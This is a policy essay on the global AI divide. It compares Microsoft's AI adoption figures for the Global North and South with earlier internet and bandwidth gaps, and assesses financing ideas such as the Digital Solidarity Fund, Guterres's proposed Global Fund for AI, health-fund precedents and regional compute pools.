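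Faster connections also opened a new gap. Martin Hilbert argued that counting subscriptions hides this gap because it treats a telephone line and a fibre-optic cable as equal. His paper *The Bad News Is That the Digital Access Divide Is Here to Stay* (2016) instead adds up the bandwidth, in bits per second, installed in each of 172 countries from 1986 to 2014. Over that period, inequality rose and fell instead of steadily shrinking. It grew when rich countries took up a new technology such as broadband and fell when the others caught up, by which time the next technology had usually appeared. Bandwidth was less equally spread in the mid-2000s than in the late 1980s, when there were only fixed telephones. The ranking of countries also changed, with China overtaking the United States in installed bandwidth in 2011.

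ITU's latest figures fit this pattern. A 3G signal, enough for basic internet use, now reaches 97% of people. The newer 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and the average mobile subscription in a high-income country carries six times as much data as one in a low-income country. Some of that extra traffic is high-definition video, which people lose little by not having, but the difference matters more when a useful service needs the faster connection.

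### Who uses AI

The only regular figures on AI use that cover most countries come from Microsoft, which sells AI. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table's 2025 figures are from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 are from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures, including a world average of 18.8%, are from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

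| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft called this a widening divide and wrote that adoption was growing nearly twice as fast in the North. That is true in percentage points, but relative to their starting levels, the North and South grew almost equally between the two halves of 2025, by 7.9% and 7.6%. The percentage-point gap has widened in every period since, while the ratio of Northern to Southern adoption has hardly changed. The gap in internet use also grew between 2000 and 2004, but the ratio more than halved, so the South was catching up in relative terms, which it is not yet doing with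 AI. However, the South starts much closer to the North with AI, at a ratio of 1.8 compared with 8.5 for internet use in 2004, largely because AI arrived on phones and networks that people already had.

These figures need some caution. Microsoft derives them from data sent by devices running its software, then adjusts for factors such as each country's mix of devices. The adjustment is largest for countries where nearly everyone goes online by phone. The estimate also counts a person who asked one question the same as a programmer who works with AI all day, and Hilbert made the same objection to counting subscriptions. The averages also combine very different countries. Use is above 70% in the United Arab Emirates, while the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, ranks only 21st, at 33%.

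Older shortages explain much of the gap in AI use. Microsoft blames unequal access to electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Language seems to have a separate effect. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after allowing for income and internet access. Price also matters, and the market is already lowering it. DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, grew in Africa without aid agency funding, and Microsoft's blog post *Global AI adoption in 2025* took that growth as a sign that people adopt what is accessible to them.

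### From access to benefit

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the steps between access to a technology and its outcomes, which help to explain why the laptops did so little in Peru. The technology determines what is possible, and access, through networks and cloud services, determines who could use it. Access creates no economic value until a firm, clinic or school adopts the technology by building it into its work. Adoption takes skills, usable data and a change in how people do their jobs, and managers may hold back because the costs come first and the returns are uncertain. Diffusion follows as the practice spreads unevenly from some firms and regions to others. Only then do productivity, wages and employment change across an economy. The process stalled at adoption in Peru, where the laptops reached classrooms but lessons stayed much the same.

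The Panel's example of success is a programme in India that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness in thousands of patients, but it worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. In a district with no eye surgeon, a patient could have been correctly diagnosed and still have gone blind. The Maitland commissioners had made the same point about telephoning a doctor.

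The design of the technology also matters, even where institutions are sound. The Panel describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. In later testing, the ordinary chatbot group did worse than students who had never had AI, while the tutoring version reduced this harm. The main harm from the Peruvian laptops was wasted money, but badly chosen AI can also leave pupils knowing less than they would have without it. The case for measuring results before expanding a programme is therefore stronger than it was for computers.

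The lesson about complements therefore applies well to AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly advises developing countries to adapt cheap "small AI" for specific tasks and local languages and to strengthen electricity, connections and skills. Much of this spending would be worthwhile even if AI fell short of expectations. As the Panel acknowledges, most studies of AI's economic effects come from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Most of the world's workers work outside these settings, so less is known about how large the benefits would be.

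The lesson about markets applies only partly to AI. Free chatbots may well reach people faster than any programme could if those people are already online, and a model that speaks and understands a local language could even help people kept offline by poor literacy. But Myanmar's government could bring prices down because it controlled the frequencies that every operator needed, and it could make coverage a condition of the licence. A small country has no comparable leverage over an AI company that serves it from abroad. If the company raises its prices or stops supporting the local language, the regulator may have no competitor to turn to.

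Levies would be harder to collect from AI companies than from telecoms companies. Universal service funds that work do so because telecoms companies have masts, shops and revenue inside the country, where the government can tax them. An AI company may have millions of users in a country but no office there. Some governments have begun to tax foreign digital services, but these taxes would raise the least in countries with the fewest paying customers, which are also the countries the market is least likely to reach without aid. The claim that outside help is necessary is most plausible for these countries.

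## Who pays: the Digital Solidarity Fund and the proposed Global Fund for AI

In February 2003, at a meeting to prepare the Geneva summit, President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed "digital solidarity" between rich and poor countries. His idea led to the Digital Solidarity Fund, the closest precedent for the Global Fund for AI that UN officials now want. The Digital Solidarity Fund raised about $6.4 million before it closed in 2009. The target for the AI fund is at least 150 times that amount, so anyone who expects states to pay jointly to close the AI divide has to explain why it would do better.

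### A fund without the large donors

According to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*, a background article for the Tunis summit, Wade's supporters saw the fund as a new way to pay for infrastructure in poor countries. Others doubted that another global fund would be manageable or effective. The governments at Geneva could not agree, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a task force that would report back before Tunis on existing and new ways of financing ICT.

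On 12 December 2003, the last day of the Geneva phase, Wade created the Digital Solidarity Fund with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the president of the Italian province of Turin. Geneva gave $395,000, Lyon €368,000 and Senegal $500,000. Accounts of the fund's origin differ partly because it was formally launched later, in Geneva on 14 March 2005. The fund belonged to the cities, regions and few national governments that chose to join, and UN member states had no obligation to contribute. *The Economist* wrote in *The Real Digital Divide* (2005) that the United Nations was launching it, an easy mistake to make because Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, had sent a warm message of support.

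The founders relied on the Geneva Principle for regular income. A public authority that adopted it put a clause in its calls for bids for ICT equipment and services, which required the winning bidder to pay 1% of the contract's value to the fund out of its profit. Adoption was voluntary, and each contract raised little. A city that spent $10 million a year on computers would bring in $100,000, and the fund would have needed clauses in $100 billion worth of contracts to raise $1 billion. Authorities also had a reason not to adopt the clause, since bidders could quote 1% more to pass the cost on to them. In the autumn of 2005, Geneva was the only authority ITU could name that applied the clause, though the small Swiss town of Delémont had promised to follow.

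In paragraph 28 of the Tunis Agenda, governments welcomed the Digital Solidarity Fund as "an innovative financial mechanism of a voluntary nature", without committing any of them to contribute. Under the same paragraph, the fund would meet specific and urgent local needs, while existing sources of finance would pay for new infrastructure.

By then the founding gifts and the pledges on ITU's list came to about $7 million at the exchange rates of the time, slightly more than the fund ever raised. Either the 1% clause brought in very little over the next four years or donors failed to pay much of what they had pledged, and probably both happened.

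Explanations for the fund's closure include its reliance on voluntary contributions, the absence of large donors, the cost of working in Geneva and poor management. The absence of large donors seems the best explanation. France was the only national government from the G8 on ITU's list, and it gave €300,000, as much as Kenya pledged and less than Nigeria. Geneva was expensive for a fund with an average income of perhaps $1.6 million a year, because even five or six staff there could use up half of that, but the same costs would have been minor for a fund with $100 million a year. Poor management may have put off later donors, but it cannot explain why the large ones stayed away at the start. Voluntary funding allowed large donors to stay away, but most foreign aid is voluntary and some of it is very large.

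### The Global Fund for AI

In 2024, the UN's Advisory Body proposed a Global Fund for AI as its fifth recommendation. The fund would pool public and private money, along with in-kind contributions such as compute, for the countries with the fewest resources of their own. Governments were more cautious in the Global Digital Compact. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, and promised only to consider them.

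UN Secretary-General António Guterres replied in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). The report sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", mainly because a country's tier affects who might be willing to finance it.

| Tier | What the country has | Likely finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and connections, few experts, little usable data, usually no AI strategy | Its own revenue, aid and philanthropy |
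| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government, early pilots in health or farming | Much the same |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups, a strategy in operation | Development banks and donors, with some private money |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, a skilled workforce, access to advanced cloud services | A larger private share |
| 4: AI developers | The ability to train large models on domestic compute | Private shares and loans |

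The fund would mostly serve tier 0. It would aim to give each country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning enough skills, compute, data and reusable models to run safe experiments, plus a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. A country with this capacity could test an AI tool in its clinics, write informed laws and send people who understand AI to negotiations on standards. Guterres expects the minimum to be about the same size in most countries at first, so it would provide far more per person in Tuvalu than in Ethiopia.

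He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He did not say how many countries, or what each would cost. Dividing the money equally among the 44 countries that the UN then classed as least developed would give each $23 million to $68 million. Even the higher figure is less than the $70 million that one company in the global South spent on a training run with rented processors. But these countries would be adapting existing models, and $23 million would pay for a good deal of training and data collection.

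Guterres also suggested that the fund could be time-limited, with an exit strategy for when it had met its goals. This fits badly with his observation that AI skills need constant updating and continuing investment. Donated processors would also soon need replacing. He seems to assume that development banks would be ready to lend by then.

The target of $1 billion to $3 billion is 156 to 469 times what the Digital Solidarity Fund raised, or roughly 100 to 300 times after inflation. Governments and philanthropists would provide the core funding. Guterres's most original suggestion is that a consortium of large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $1 billion this way would require $10 trillion in transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one, and raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion or $6 trillion.

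The United Nations report does not define the relevant transactions, but if sales counted, a company with $400 billion in annual sales would give between $40 million and $200 million a year. Ten such companies could reach $1 billion in six months at the higher rate, or two and a half years at the lower. They could easily afford it, but it is much less certain that they would pay, because nobody could oblige the consortium to do so, whereas the city of Geneva could at least oblige its own suppliers.

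The other options include donations from digital currency exchanges, joint financing with development banks, and debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels a loan if the debtor spends an equivalent sum on AI capacity. Debt swaps still require creditors willing to forgo repayment. Companies could also provide compute credits or training without profit, and would gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools". This is close to what McNeil fears, an assistance programme that wins customers for the companies that already dominate. The Global Solutions Initiative, a policy research network, has urged that any voluntary mechanism be designed to prevent conflicts of interest. Guterres did propose some safeguards, including public records of contributions and decisions and an advisory group in which commercial interests would not predominate.

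He does not mention the Digital Solidarity Fund in the text of the report, although it also combined voluntary membership, a small percentage of technology spending and a promise to complement existing finance. He took his precedents chiefly from universal service funds and global health.

### What the health funds had

The health funds are the best reason for hope. According to Guterres's report, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and worked in over 100 countries. *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) credits the Global Fund partnership with helping to save 72 million lives. That is the fund's own estimate, but even if the true number is much lower, its record shows that governments sometimes pay for a common fund on a very large scale.

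In July 2001, before the health fund existed, G8 leaders in Genoa announced pledges of $1.3 billion to it. The United States has since provided about a third of the fund's money, while Wade's fund never had a donor of that kind.

Unitaid, which works to make medicines cheaper and more widely available, has received over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. Guterres cited the charge as an inspiration for donations by technology platforms, but France and the other governments that introduced it made it compulsory for passengers. In 2010 a foundation financed by Unitaid tried a voluntary version, MassiveGood, which invited travellers to add about two dollars when they booked. It raised very little and ended the next year. Universal service funds, his other example, also collect compulsory levies. Both precedents are arguments for a tax, which Guterres expressly did not propose.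 He had little choice, because the Compact had asked him for voluntary options and the UN cannot levy taxes.

Vaccine bonds are backed by another kind of binding commitment, in which donor governments legally pledge to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank manages the bond sales, and the cash goes at once to Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines in poor countries. The donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. Borrowing early makes sense for vaccines because a child vaccinated today may be protected for decades. Guterres thought that similar bonds would particularly suit data centres. The building and its power supply might well outlast the debt, but donors could still be paying for the first set of processors ten years after the operator had discarded them.

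Health funds also buy things that are easier to count. An auditor can check how many mosquito nets arrived and how many patients are taking their pills. Guterres wants to tie AI grants to results in the same way, but some of the obvious milestones are easy to meet on paper. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, so a fund could report rapid progress by paying consultants to write some. The report's own example of success is a German training course for officials, over 87% of whose graduates reportedly "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It is unclear what this means, since national strategies are implemented by governments, not individual graduates. A better milestone would be whether a ministry can find errors in a model's answers in the country's main local language.

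Governments could still give an AI fund binding pledges and better milestones, but even the strongest of the health funds, the Global Fund, is now short of money. It sought $18 billion at its replenishment in November 2025 and received pledges of a little over $11 billion. In *The Global Fund at a Crossroads*, Ibrahim called the result substantial but insufficient to maintain the fund's current approach. An AI fund would seek money from many of the same governments, for a benefit that is harder to demonstrate.

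### The dispute at WSIS+20

Governments argued about finance again in 2025, during the twenty-year review of the World Summit. The Group of 77 wanted new mechanisms to pay for digital development. The United States opposed them, and the European Union preferred to make better use of the existing ones. The text the General Assembly adopted in December created no fund, but it provided for a task force to examine the financing and report in 2027. Governments had also responded to a similar disagreement in 2003 with a task force instead of a fund.

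Opponents of new funds have a reasonable case. Every fund needs a board, staff, auditors and a system for judging applications, and a small fund can spend much of its income on them, as the Geneva fund probably did. Development banks already have all of these and long experience of the countries concerned. Guterres himself warned that new AI initiatives might duplicate one another's work and compete for money, citing the fragmentation of climate finance.

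The G77's best answer is that existing institutions do not suit the countries most in need. The Advisory Body had found that the UN's existing funds had limited expertise in AI, had difficulty raising private money and did not always pay national governments directly. A development bank can lend, but a tier 0 country may have no project that would earn enough to repay the loan. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre took a similar position, calling for financing to back the commitments governments had already made.

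Making better use of existing mechanisms is a sensible compromise as long as they have money. International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026) reported that official development aid fell by a record 23% in 2025. Amina Mohammed, the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, expected the UN development agencies' revenue to be 21% lower by 2027 and described this as an "existential threat". The same shortage also makes it harder to raise money for a new fund.

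### Where the fund stands

Guterres has continued to campaign for the fund. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion, the top of his earlier range (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He noted that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which shows that the money exists but not that companies will contribute it. In July 2026, he told governments that he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund and asked them to back it, but he named no contributors (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the fundraising.

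Governments want the help. ITU reported that in the consultations before the July meeting, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. But a government can rank capacity-building first without committing any money to it.

The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023, gives some idea of what governments will pay. It supports work on AI governance, digital public services and open-source software. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), the fund's annual report, puts total commitments at $8.6 million as of March 2026, the largest of them $2 million. Donors include Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, but not the United States or China. The fund pays for advice and coordination and has never sought billions, so the total doesn't mean it has failed. Still, the total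 is in the same range as what the Digital Solidarity Fund raised, and somewhat less after inflation.

### Other ways to pay

Some alternatives need no common fund. The UN-backed Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building connects national institutions that offer each other training and expertise. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started it. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 14 countries that had nominated centres by February 2026, including Brazil, China, India and Senegal. By July there were more than 20, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) dates the network's formal establishment to 5 July.

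Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" of services it can provide. The director of a Saudi programme to train women in AI presented it as an example. It had 29,000 registrations and 6,000 graduates from 86 countries in a year, so the director's completion rate of 89% must leave out most of those who registered. Online courses like this are cheap to extend to another country, but processors are expensive to provide, and a network that depends on what its members can spare may have few to offer.

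The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) have a more ambitious plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, through which they hope to mobilise $10 billion. According to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, it is starting with five countries. Development banks normally use "mobilise" to include loans and the private investment that their own money attracts. Such a plan can raise far more than an appeal for grants, but it tends to favour countries where investors expect a return. Guterres wrote that many announcements like that of the $60 billion Africa-wide AI fund in 2025 did not clearly identify where the money would come from. He added that even if that fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

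China offers a route outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). Analysts quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and China presents its cheap open models as a public good. One large sponsor can act faster than a UN fund that must first persuade many donors, and the Digital Solidarity Fund's main weakness was that it had no such sponsor. But the sponsor can also decide whom to help and when to stop, so a country that joins to escape dependence on American companies may come to depend on Chinese ones.

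According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of processors to give every country in a region a basic level of compute. These pools would fall between national projects and a global fund. Sharing the processors would keep them busier than if each small state bought its own. Members would still have to agree on which country hosts the processors, who gets to use them first and who pays to replace them.
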